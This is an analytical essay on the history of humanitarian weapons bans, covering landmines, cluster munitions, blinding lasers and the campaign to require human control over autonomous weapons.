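The campaign's best evidence came from surgeons. *Toward a global ban on landmines* reports that mines had wounded 23% of the 14,221 people who sought treatment at four Red Cross hospitals between January 1991 and July 1992, or nearly 3,300 patients. The Red Cross's rehabilitation staff calculated that a child injured at age ten would need about 25 artificial legs over a lifetime, at $125 each, in countries where people earned $10 to $15 a month. Hospital records miss people who died on the way, and four hospitals near war zones are weak evidence about the world as a whole. But the figures were enough to establish that the harm was large and lasted for the rest of a patient's life.

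Senator Patrick Leahy met a boy in a Central American hospital who had lost the use of a leg to a mine, and in 1992 he got Congress to suspend American exports of anti-personnel mines. President George H. W. Bush signed the measure that October, the month the ICBL began. Campaigners objected to rules that described an acceptable mine, but they welcomed this moratorium because it halted exports without doing that.

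Campaigners still had to answer the claim that armies needed landmines. John English's history in UNODA describes how the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation used its military contacts to find officers who would publicly express doubts about mines. Alfred Gray, a retired head of the US Marine Corps, said, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else." The Red Cross brought officers, diplomats and campaigners together at seminars, where nearly everyone agreed that mines had some military use, but only in a few cases. Its 1996 study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found little evidence that the mines had decided any of them. The Red Cross already supported a ban by then, so the study was not neutral. Mines could also have been useful without deciding a conflict, as most military equipment is.

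In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the standard academic account of why these efforts worked, Richard Price argues that campaigners changed how governments saw a familiar weapon. They produced information nobody else had collected, built networks that included sympathetic officials, and linked mines to existing taboos. Aryeh Neier, formerly of Human Rights Watch, had advised them in 1993 to stigmatize mines as earlier generations had stigmatized chemical weapons. After enough states had changed sides, others followed because they did not want to be grouped with disreputable holdouts.

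The comparison with poison gas helps to explain the refusal of conditions. Nobody proposes making nerve agents safer, so a campaign that negotiated over the battery life of mines would have undermined the comparison. Goose added a legal argument. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to weigh the expected military gain against the expected civilian harm, but a soldier who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it or when. A 30-day timer weakens this argument considerably, because it limits how far ahead the soldier has to predict. The argument still applies during those 30 days, since either a soldier or a child could set off the mine.

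Campaigners brought petitions with 1.7 million signatures to Vienna in 1995 and got almost nothing. Some disappointed diplomats began meeting informally with the campaigners. In May 1996, on the day the CCW adopted its amended protocol, Canada invited dissatisfied governments to Ottawa. Fifty states took part that October, and another 24, nearly all opposed to a ban, came as observers. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates, including some of his allies, by calling for a finished treaty within about a year.

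States chose whether to take part in the Ottawa process. Those that wanted a ban negotiated it, and the rest could watch or stay away. Austria led the drafting, and more than 80 countries finalized the text at Oslo in September 1997. Adopting the text required a two-thirds majority, so blocking it would have taken almost 30 votes.

The rules mattered most in the talks with the United States, which wanted to keep mines in Korea and to go on placing anti-personnel mines around its anti-tank mines. Under consensus rules it could have insisted on both, but at Oslo it had to persuade the other states, and neither the campaigners nor Canada would accept the second demand. The finished treaty still had exceptions. It left out anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, and it let armies keep some mines to train deminers. Campaigners had demanded "no exceptions"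 mainly to oppose those that would have made the ban ineffective. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

### Cluster munitions and the protocol of 2011

The argument over cluster munitions was more technical, because the weapon is lawful in principle when it works as intended. Much of the long-term harm comes from bomblets that fail to explode on impact and can later explode like mines. A government could therefore propose to keep cluster munitions but require a low failure rate, usually 1%.

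Israel's war in Lebanon in 2006 tested that idea. Israel fired the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism and a claimed failure rate of about 1% in trials. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites for Norwegian People's Aid in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) and concluded that failures in combat were several times as common, and could reach about 10%. The exact rate is uncertain because they had to estimate how many bomblets had landed, but the gap was too large for counting errors to explain. Mechanisms that work well on a test range fail more often when bomblets land on soft ground, in vegetation or at awkward angles.

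The CCW could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks modelled on Ottawa, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. They dropped failure rates as a criterion. The convention exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The ban therefore still contains a technical standard, but an inspector can check most of these features by examining the weapon, whereas the 1% rule relied on the manufacturer's test results.

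The largest holders of cluster munitions, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, stayed out of the ban. They continued to discuss a weaker protocol in the CCW, and a draft was ready for the review conference in November 2011. The draft would have outlawed cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have remained legal if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, and states could have delayed compliance for up to 12 years.

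There were serious reasons to accept the draft protocol. By American estimates, the countries outside the ban held at least 85% of the world's cluster munitions. The United States said the protocol would immediately forbid it to use more than two million of its own cluster munitions, containing over 100 million bomblets. These countries were not going to join the 2008 convention, so rejecting a weak rule would in practice leave them with no rule. The draft also stated that it would not affect any country's obligations under the convention.

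The Cluster Munition Coalition, which had campaigned for the ban, lobbied governments to reject the draft, and the Red Cross also criticized it. They pointed out that weapons made before 1980 were more than 30 years old and that armies would soon scrap many of them anyway. Self-destruct mechanisms had worked less well than expected as a safeguard in Lebanon. Above all, states had never adopted a weaker humanitarian treaty on a weapon after a strong one, and campaigners feared that users of cluster munitions would cite the protocol as permission. On the last day, 50 states declared that they could not accept the text, and the conference ended without a protocol.

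Campaigners thus benefited from the consensus rule they had long complained about. A single objection would have blocked the draft, so it is difficult to say how much their lobbying added. It may have helped, since several states that had joined the ban had been willing to consider the draft, and having 50 objectors made it easier for each one to object.

The history of mines only partly supports the fear of legitimizing a weapon. The amended mines protocol of 1996 did not relieve the pressure on governments, and if anything its weakness helped to produce the Ottawa process. But that protocol came before the mine ban, which replaced it for most states. The weak rule proposed in 2011 would have come after the cluster munitions ban and given hesitant governments an easier alternative. It is also doubtful that the 2011 rule would have prevented much harm. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily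 in Syria and Ukraine, and many of the types involved were made in the 1980s or later, so the cut-off date would not have covered them. The clearest loss from the proposal's failure was an immediate American prohibition on two million weapons.

### The American 1% rule

In the summer of 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the US Defense Department under Robert Gates announced a condition for using cluster munitions. From 2019, American forces would use only those that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, senior commanders had to approve the use of any that left more.

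A 1% failure rate would have left far fewer unexploded bomblets. A standard American rocket of the time, the M26, carried 644 bomblets, and a launcher could fire 12 rockets, or 7,728 bomblets, in one volley. About 16% failed in Army tests, a rate that would leave roughly 1,240 unexploded bomblets per volley, compared with about 77 at 1%.

The army never got a replacement in the quantities it wanted. Textron marketed its Sensor Fuzed Weapon as meeting the standard, but announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapon, citing falling orders and the political climate. In November 2017, with 13 months left, the Pentagon dropped the deadline. The new policy let commanders approve the use of the old weapons until better ones replaced them, and set no date for the replacement. Officials, who were worried about North Korea at the time, argued that giving up the old stock without a substitute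 would leave a serious gap in a major war.

Nobody outside the American government could hold it to the 2008 policy, so the policy was easy to adopt and abandon. A separate law restricted exports of cluster munitions with failure rates above 1%, but President Biden used a waiver in July 2023 to send Ukraine artillery shells whose failure rate the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35%. Because he needed a waiver, he at least had to make the decision openly.

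This history shows the failure of one voluntary condition that depended on a product that did not yet exist. Campaigners sometimes present it as proof that conditions fail in general, but a treaty with the same 1% standard would have been harder to drop. Such a treaty would still have faced all the measurement problems that the M85 exposed.

### What states did with their weapons

Members of both bans have destroyed large stockpiles. According to the ICBL, 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have finished destroying their stocks, a total of 55 million mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still held mines in late 2025. Members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed about 1.5 million weapons containing 179 million bomblets. In December 2023, Peru destroyed the last stock that any member had declared by then.

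Members of the two treaties have rarely used the banned weapons. No member of the cluster munitions convention is known to have used cluster munitions since joining. The mine treaty has a somewhat worse record. There is growing evidence that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, and Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying them along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. More than 50 members have also not passed the laws needed to punish violations at home.

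Most non-members have stopped trading in mines and rarely or never lay them, but a few ignore the norm. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the ICBL's monitoring began in 1999, Russia has used them on a vast scale in Ukraine, and Iran and North Korea have reportedly laid them along their borders. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be producing or developing mines in 2025. Russia joined the amended mines protocol in 2005, but the protocol's conditions have hardly restrained it any more than the ban has.

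The United States long kept to most of the landmine treaty's rules without joining. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015) argues that the treaty changed what other governments, including allies, considered normal, and that American officials adjusted to this while still defending their right to use mines. Two wars against Iraq support this argument. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines, including anti-vehicle mines, in the Gulf War of 1991, but are not known to have used any in the 2003 invasion. However, the 2003 war was a fast advance on Baghdad, and commanders had learned in 1991 that their own mines got in their way, so military convenience could also explain the change.

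In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to transfer anti-personnel mines or use them outside Korea, but it broke that promise when it sent some to Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the geographical limit and ordered a new policy that would let commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate themselves. American restraint had lasted about three decades, a considerable effect for a treaty the United States never joined, but it ended once officials saw a use for the weapon again.

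The United States last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003, five years before the convention banning them existed, and its only known use since then was a strike in Yemen in 2009. The convention may have helped to prolong this restraint but cannot have started it, which is a reason to be careful about crediting treaties for changes in how states behave.

### What the casualty figures can show

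*Landmine Monitor 2026*, the latest edition of the ICBL's annual survey, recorded 6,929 casualties for 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 people whose fate is presumably unknown. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that about 84% of the casualties were civilians.

These numbers cover more than the weapons that the Mine Ban Treaty forbids. *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026), by the campaign's researchers at Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, includes people hurt by mines of every kind, leftover cluster bomblets, and other abandoned or unexploded munitions. In the previous year's survey, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, or about a quarter. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused 2,077.

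Just over half of the world's casualties in 2025 were in two countries that have never joined the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). Myanmar is in a civil war in which both sides lay mines. In Syria, people who went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024 found old munitions in their fields and houses.

Syria also accounts for most of the recent increase. The world total rose by 650 between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, while Syria's rose by 587 and Myanmar's fell by 138. Later revisions may change these figures slightly. The withdrawals from the treaty cannot have contributed, because the first took effect on 27 December 2025 and none of the withdrawing countries was at war.

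The longer-term figures are more favourable to the ban. The Monitor recorded more than 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, even though its researchers were getting better at finding them. Clearance and an end to several wars probably account for much of the fall, and the treaty helped with clearance by setting deadlines for its members and giving donors a reason to fund the work. MAG, the demining charity that helped to found the campaign, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. A conditional treaty could also have required clearance, and the amended protocol does, but without fixed deadlines or comparable funding.

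Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are probably the best measure of harm from banned weapons. They roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, to the highest number since 2011. This increase reflects worse on the ban than the total casualty count does, and it happened before any state withdrew from the treaty.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. In September 2024 it gave notice that it was leaving the cluster munitions convention, and it left in March 2025, although it had no cluster munitions. Its government said that it needed every available means of defence against Russia. Campaigners warned that others would follow. Later in March, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and in April Finland announced that it planned to leave too.

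The three Baltic states left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland left on 10 January 2026. Poland followed on 20 February, bringing the number of departures to five (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Lebanon has joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

The military reasons are harder to assess than the political ones. Latvia's armed forces studied withdrawal in January 2024 and advised against it. Their commander said that modern weapons could do the job better and that minefields needed constant watching. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, that there was currently no need to leave. Finland's forces said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines critical. The ICBL treats these assessments as evidence that the withdrawals were unnecessary. They do show that the armed forces were not the first to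 ask for withdrawal, at least in public. But a weapon that an army can manage without may still be useful, and Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

Campaigners won the ban in the 1990s partly by persuading governments that mines had little military value, at a time when few European governments expected an invasion. That argument works only as long as governments believe it. The moral argument, that the harm to civilians rules out mines even if they work, does not depend on the security situation, but apparently it was not enough on its own for these five.

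Leaving the mine ban seems to have done modest damage to the five states' reputations. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and at least 22 member states expressed concern. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members collectively expressed "regret", and New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak. If stigma worked as campaigners hoped, the reaction should have been stronger, or the five states should have hesitated more before leaving. All five had regularly condemned Russia's mines until they decided to leave.

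Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will produce mines. Finland plans to acquire a million, about as many as it destroyed when it joined the treaty. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) condemns the plan as a threat to civilians.

In July 2025 Ukraine took the legally stranger step of telling the UN that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ends. Withdrawing would not have released it sooner, because a state that gives notice during an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine relies instead on the general law of treaties, which sometimes releases a state after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argues that when it joined, it was counting on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it.

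The ICBL replies that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and was obviously written for wars. It also argues that the rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict. That argument is weaker, because the article it cites only leaves questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities unsettled by the law of treaties. The withdrawal clause is a better answer to Ukraine, since its drafters foresaw that a member at war might want to withdraw and decided not to let it. The other members took the same view in December 2025, when they affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. They cannot enforce this against a country fighting for its survival, and few would want to.

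The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty are still bound by the amended protocol of 1996. Any anti-personnel mines they lay must be detectable. The mines must also destroy or disable themselves on the schedule that campaigners earlier declined to discuss, unless soldiers fence and guard the area.

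## Why could blinding lasers be banned before they were widely used?

Diplomats meeting in Vienna in October 1995 deadlocked over landmines but agreed to ban lasers built to blind people. Such weapons had hurt very few people by then. Britain had put a dazzling laser on some warships in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought that lasers had probably damaged eyes in the Iran-Iraq war, but no army had blinding lasers in general service. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the talks, noted in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that 1868 was the last time states had outlawed a weapon before it was used in battle.

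A laser needs little energy to blind someone because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the light about 100,000 times more intense. Doctors in the 1990s had no treatment for the burn. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) gives the most dangerous wavelengths as roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres. The rangefinder on the American M1 tank works at 1,064 nanometres, which is within that range. About 30 countries had military lasers, many of which measured distances or guided bombs. Negotiators therefore could not outlaw the dangerous wavelengths without outlawing equipment that armies relied on.

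### The Red Cross and its experts

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought the idea was science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts. In June 1989 it asked engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers whether anyone was likely to make such weapons and whether the weapons would blind people. Two smaller meetings in 1990 examined the physics and medicine of laser injuries and compared blindness with other war wounds. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law with some of the scientists. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding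 soldiers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

A public campaign would have been difficult at this stage. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of patients, but the victims of blinding lasers were mostly hypothetical. Officials were also harder to persuade of the legal principle. Doswald-Beck found that they readily accepted a duty to protect civilians but doubted that the law limited what an army could do to enemy soldiers in combat. Experts could at least settle the factual questions, and officials who attended meetings in a personal capacity could listen without committing their governments.

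American military lawyers made the most detailed case against a ban in *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), which the Red Cross later republished. They argued that lasers were more humane than shell fragments and bullets, which also blind people and are more likely to kill them. They also thought it absurd that, under a ban, a laser guiding a missile towards a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but aiming the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away would be illegal.

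The Red Cross's experts replied that most wounded soldiers do not die. By their figures, conventional weapons killed about 25 of every 100 soldiers they hit, and half of the 75 wounded returned to duty within 50 days. Out of 100 blinded soldiers, none would return. Even people who would prefer 100 blind soldiers to 25 dead ones could not be sure that lasers would save those 25, because armies planned to use lasers alongside guns, and a soldier who cannot see is an easy target. The tank example is weaker than it looks, because the law of war often distinguishes intended harm from side effects, although it usually does so to protect civilians.

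People also already understood and feared blindness, even if the weapon was unfamiliar. In September 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

The brochure was part of a more public effort. Rosert and Sauer credit the Red Cross's strategy of educating governments instead of shaming them, but this describes the early years better than the final year. Most governments were still indifferent after the four meetings. France had called the CCW conference to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press hard for wording that allowed other proposals. From late 1994 the Red Cross briefed journalists, lobbied ministries and recruited associations of doctors, veterans and blind people. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol. Only the United States opposed having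 one at all.

### The American reversal

Two developments that spring meant officials could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as science fiction. The Chinese company Norinco displayed a laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a sales leaflet advertising its power to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American laser weapon programmes. The most advanced, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), fitted onto an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet.

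Doswald-Beck writes that the report, the press coverage and further contacts by the Red Cross prompted a high-level review in the Pentagon. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) describes an intense and often emotional debate inside the Pentagon over the summer. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry asking for a policy against deliberate blinding.

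The Pentagon's decisions that summer were poorly coordinated. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training versions. The next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban their use. The conference opened in Vienna three and a half weeks later.

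### Banning the weapon or banning the act

The Red Cross proposed a rule that began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." This rule would have covered a soldier who deliberately blinded someone with a rangefinder, whereas a ban on blinding weapons covers only devices designed to blind. Several governments were unwilling to ban blinding by every means, but most would have accepted a ban on deliberate blinding with lasers.

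The United States and Britain objected to the draft because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. Britain also said it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The fear of prosecution seems exaggerated, because the draft already exempted incidental blinding and courts are used to deciding whether someone acted deliberately. The German delegation answered that the real concern was soldiers as potential victims. Germany proposed forbidding commanders to order blinding, but China thought this too lenient because a soldier might blind people on their own initiative.

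The protocol needed consensus, which gave the objectors a strong position, and the chairman had set aside only four half-days for lasers. On 3 October a few of the states most concerned worked out a compromise and presented it to the rest as the only one possible. Its central wording came from Perry's policy, which was barely a month old. Fifteen states said they would have liked a stricter text, but none blocked it.

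The American delegation did not get everything it wanted. France understood "specifically designed" to mean "exclusively designed", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The Americans said they meant something broader, and the Red Cross persuaded the conference to write that meaning into the text. Austria also won a ban on transfers. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, and the conference left production out.

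### What the protocol permits

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of lasers designed, as "their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. When using other lasers, states must take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness, including by training their troops. The protocol therefore bans one kind of laser and sets conditional limits on the rest, and it exempts blinding that is incidental to a legitimate military use.

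That exemption includes lasers "used against optical equipment", which creates the biggest loophole. A laser can disable a camera without hurting anyone, but it passes through binoculars and burns the eyes behind them. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone in this way is deliberate and so cannot count as incidental. Arkin reads the text as prohibiting only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck's reading fits the purpose of the protocol better, but Arkin's fits the wording of Article 1 better, because a weapon designed solely to blind people through binoculars is not designed to blind "unenhanced vision".

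Dazzlers, lasers meant to impair sight only temporarily, are also legal. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. According to Norinco's figures, reported in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the ZM-87 could injure eyes within two to three kilometres and cause temporary flash blindness within ten. A soldier who misjudges the distance could therefore blind someone with a laser meant to dazzle. Governments can call such a device a dazzler, and to prove them wrong, an outsider would need to know what its designers intended.

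The ban's scope also depends on which injuries medicine can treat. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200, meaning the victim cannot see at 20 feet what most people see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this test suited cataracts better than burnt retinas, but some insisted on a numerical threshold, and one said it would help its weapons designers. A writer on the legal site Just Security argues that advances in treating blindness could make the ban obsolete. If surgeons learned to restore a burnt retina, a laser that caused only curable injuries would arguably fall outside the ban without any state voting to change it.

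### What states did afterwards

The Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the LCMS programme on 5 October 1995, the day negotiators settled the protocol's text. The Army had planned to buy about 2,500 of the weapons for $275 million. Its lawyers had always described the LCMS as a device for use against optical equipment, so the government could have tried to keep it under the protocol's exemption for such devices. Doswald-Beck took the cancellation as a sign that states were following the protocol's purpose and not just its wording. Norinco also appeared to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale.

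But less than a month later, an American military lawyer wrote that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, and that blinding an individual was therefore still legal. Two members of Congress complained, and in May 1996 Perry rejected this interpretation. He added that the department did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use, although the protocol allowed research and production.

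The protocol took effect in July 1998, and an undated United Nations record lists 109 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Iran, North Korea and Syria have not joined. In the 1990s, the Pentagon suspected all three of wanting to turn commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. In 2003, American officials suspected that North Korea had aimed a ZM-87 laser at two Apache helicopters, though no crew members were injured.

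More recent accusations mostly concern dazzling. In 2018 the Pentagon said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American aircrew. In February 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded some Filipino sailors with a laser. In 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea, and Britain accused a Russian ship, the Yantar, of pointing lasers at British pilots. China has denied the accusations against it. None of the accusing governments reported permanent blindness, but the incidents suggest that the protocol has done little to discourage crews from aiming lasers at people.

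Lasers that attack equipment have meanwhile become ordinary weapons. The US Navy's ODIN laser dazzles drones' sensors, and in December 2025 Israel's armed forces received Iron Beam, which burns through rockets and drones. The ban does not apply to these lasers because they are not designed to blind people, though crews must still take precautions to protect eyesight.

### Did states give up only what they did not want?

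Sceptics argue that the ban succeeded because states gave up nothing they needed. In the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), President Clinton asked for approval to ratify the protocol and wrote that blinding lasers "are not needed by our military forces". A senior Pentagon official had said much the same in 1995, and Human Rights Watch had reached a similar conclusion while campaigning for the ban. The beam needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the gunner cannot easily tell whether it has hit anyone. The United States had reportedly spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one. The sceptics' argument matters beyond lasers because Human Rights Watch has promoted the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons.

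Still, parts of the American military wanted blinding lasers. The Army had just signed a contract, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat. Without the campaign and the letters from Congress, the Army would probably have received its 50 lasers and considered full production in early 1997, as planned. The military lost little by giving up the weapon because its usefulness was limited, but the programmes had survived for two decades despite that.

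A government can also want a weapon and still prefer that nobody has it. American troops relied heavily on binoculars, sights and other optics, and the Marines worried that an enemy with cheap lasers could make this equipment dangerous to use. That gave the United States a self-interested reason to support the ban, even if the weapon was useful. Clinton told the Senate that the United States was committed to preventing the emergence of blinding lasers.

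It is less clear whether the protocol explains why armies have not blinded people on a large scale since. Bullets, missiles and drones do most of what a blinding laser could do, and the protocol has no inspections that would reveal a hidden stockpile. Cost and weight explain less of the restraint than they did in 1995, when an LCMS cost at least $85,000 and a ZM-87 weighed 73 pounds, because lasers have since become much cheaper and lighter. The protocol and the stigma around blinding probably explain some of it. Armies have had little reason to break the ban, because it allows the rangefinders, target designators and anti-drone lasers they value more.

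## Why did the campaign against autonomous weapons add conditions to its call for a ban?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. It asked states to outlaw fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, before armies came to rely on them, as states had done with blinding lasers. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* describes the launch as a pre-emptive step against developing, producing and using such weapons. The campaign now has more than 300 member organizations, and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* gives its aim as a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

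### How the demand changed

The campaign added conditions gradually, because its original demand already contained the idea behind them. If the problem with a weapon is that no human controls it, a treaty can ban such weapons or require armies to keep control of the weapons they use. In March 2019, Stop Killer Robots (2019) asked CCW delegates for a treaty that did both, but still called it a "ban treaty". That September, France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at the UN. Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots:’ Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019) urged them to start negotiating a pre-emptive ban instead.

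Two months later the campaign published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), prepared with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. Under the proposed treaty, states would accept a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature raise fundamental moral or legal problems, and accept positive obligations to maintain that control over every other weapon that selects and attacks targets.

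The campaign divides meaningful human control into three kinds of requirement. The person using the weapon must understand how it works and what is happening in the area, and have time to think. The weapon must be predictable, and the user must be able to intervene after switching it on. The weapon must also be limited in where it operates, for how long and against what. Stop Killer Robots (2020) preferred "control" to "judgment" because "judgment" implied a weaker human role. The choice of word mattered because American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment".

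In May 2021 the Red Cross asked states for binding rules with a similar structure. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, and a person would have to be able to switch them off. In 2011 the Red Cross had leaned towards regulation, while the campaign's future founders were about to demand a ban, but both came to support this two-tier approach.

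Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) sets out the two bans the campaign now asks for. The first covers weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The campaign's policy page gives the example of a weapon that could change its type of target during an operation without human approval. The second covers weapons that target people, even if a human is in control.

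The table shows how each proposal, read plainly, would treat four weapons. The middle column shows the alternative that Rosert and Sauer recommended in 2020, which would require human control without a separate ban.

| May an army use this weapon? | 2013 ban | Duty of human control only | Current two-tier proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor supervises | Yes | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
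| A drone that hunts tanks for one hour in an area the commander chose | Probably not | Yes, if the commander has enough control | Yes, with conditions |
| A drone that hunts soldiers for one hour in the same area | Probably not | Yes, if the commander has enough control | No |
| A drone that hunts tanks with no limit on time or area | No | No | No |

The two-tier proposal is therefore less strict than the original demand on some weapons that attack equipment, but just as strict on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots plays down this change. Its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) says the campaign has consistently called for a treaty that rejects automated killing and ensures human control since 2013.

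### Why a simple ban was a poor fit

The campaign, Stop Killer Robots, accepts that autonomy is a feature of weapons rather than a type of weapon. It describes sensor-based targeting as "a function of a weapons system". That function is hard to outlaw because so many weapons can have it.

Some autonomous weapons were also in service long before the campaign began. Rosert and Sauer count the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it finds a target, as fully autonomous. Automated guns and missiles have defended ships and bases for decades without any AI. A ban on everything that selects and attacks targets would have covered these defences, which navies were unlikely to give up. But if the ban covered only "fully" autonomous weapons, any government could avoid it by describing its own weapon as slightly less than fully autonomous.

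The two-tier approach reduces this problem by covering every weapon whose sensors determine what it attacks. Stop Killer Robots' *FAQ Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* explains that the broad scope is meant to keep problematic technology from escaping regulation. A government that successfully argues that its weapon falls outside the banned tier still has to meet the other tier's conditions, whereas under a simple ban it would have no further obligations.

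The campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, would also weaken as the technology improved. Supporters of autonomous weapons say they could be cheaper, faster and more precise than human gunners, and could keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. The laws of war contain no explicit rule that a human must control each weapon, so campaigners could not simply say that an accurate autonomous weapon was already illegal.

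The campaign has since put more weight on how these weapons make decisions than on how often they make mistakes. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) says the campaign's concerns arise from the automated process itself. It objects to the loss of human control and to "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data, and neither objection depends on today's error rates.

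The reason for the change in 2019 is less clear. Rosert and Sauer's article came out in May 2020 and the Red Cross position a year later, so neither can have caused it, and Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign had already begun to embrace a positive obligation. A change of staff is not an obvious cause either, since veterans of earlier bans were still running the campaign. Its leaders may have concluded that a simple ban did not suit the technology, or wanted to attract governments that would not sign one. The published documents are consistent with both explanations.

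### Should the campaign have dropped the ban altogether?

Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to go further and stop calling for a "ban". They thought it should ask states to write a requirement of human control into humanitarian law. Negotiators would then not have to define a killer robot. They could discuss what people must do when they use any weapon, whether a drone or a ship's gun.

Rosert and Sauer also advised campaigners to argue from human dignity. On this view, letting a machine decide who dies treats a person as an object, which wrongs soldiers as well as civilians, even if the machine never makes a mistake. They expected the public to react more strongly to this argument than to legal ones, and the argument would still apply if sensors improved.

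But if autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, supporters of this argument would have to accept more civilian deaths for the sake of how the decision to kill was made. Artillery also kills people without considering them as individuals, and few people think a gunner's distant decision makes those deaths dignified. Supporters can reply that somebody decided to fire the artillery and can answer for it. That is a good reason to require human control, but it does not obviously rule out a drone that a commander orders to hunt soldiers in a small area for an hour.

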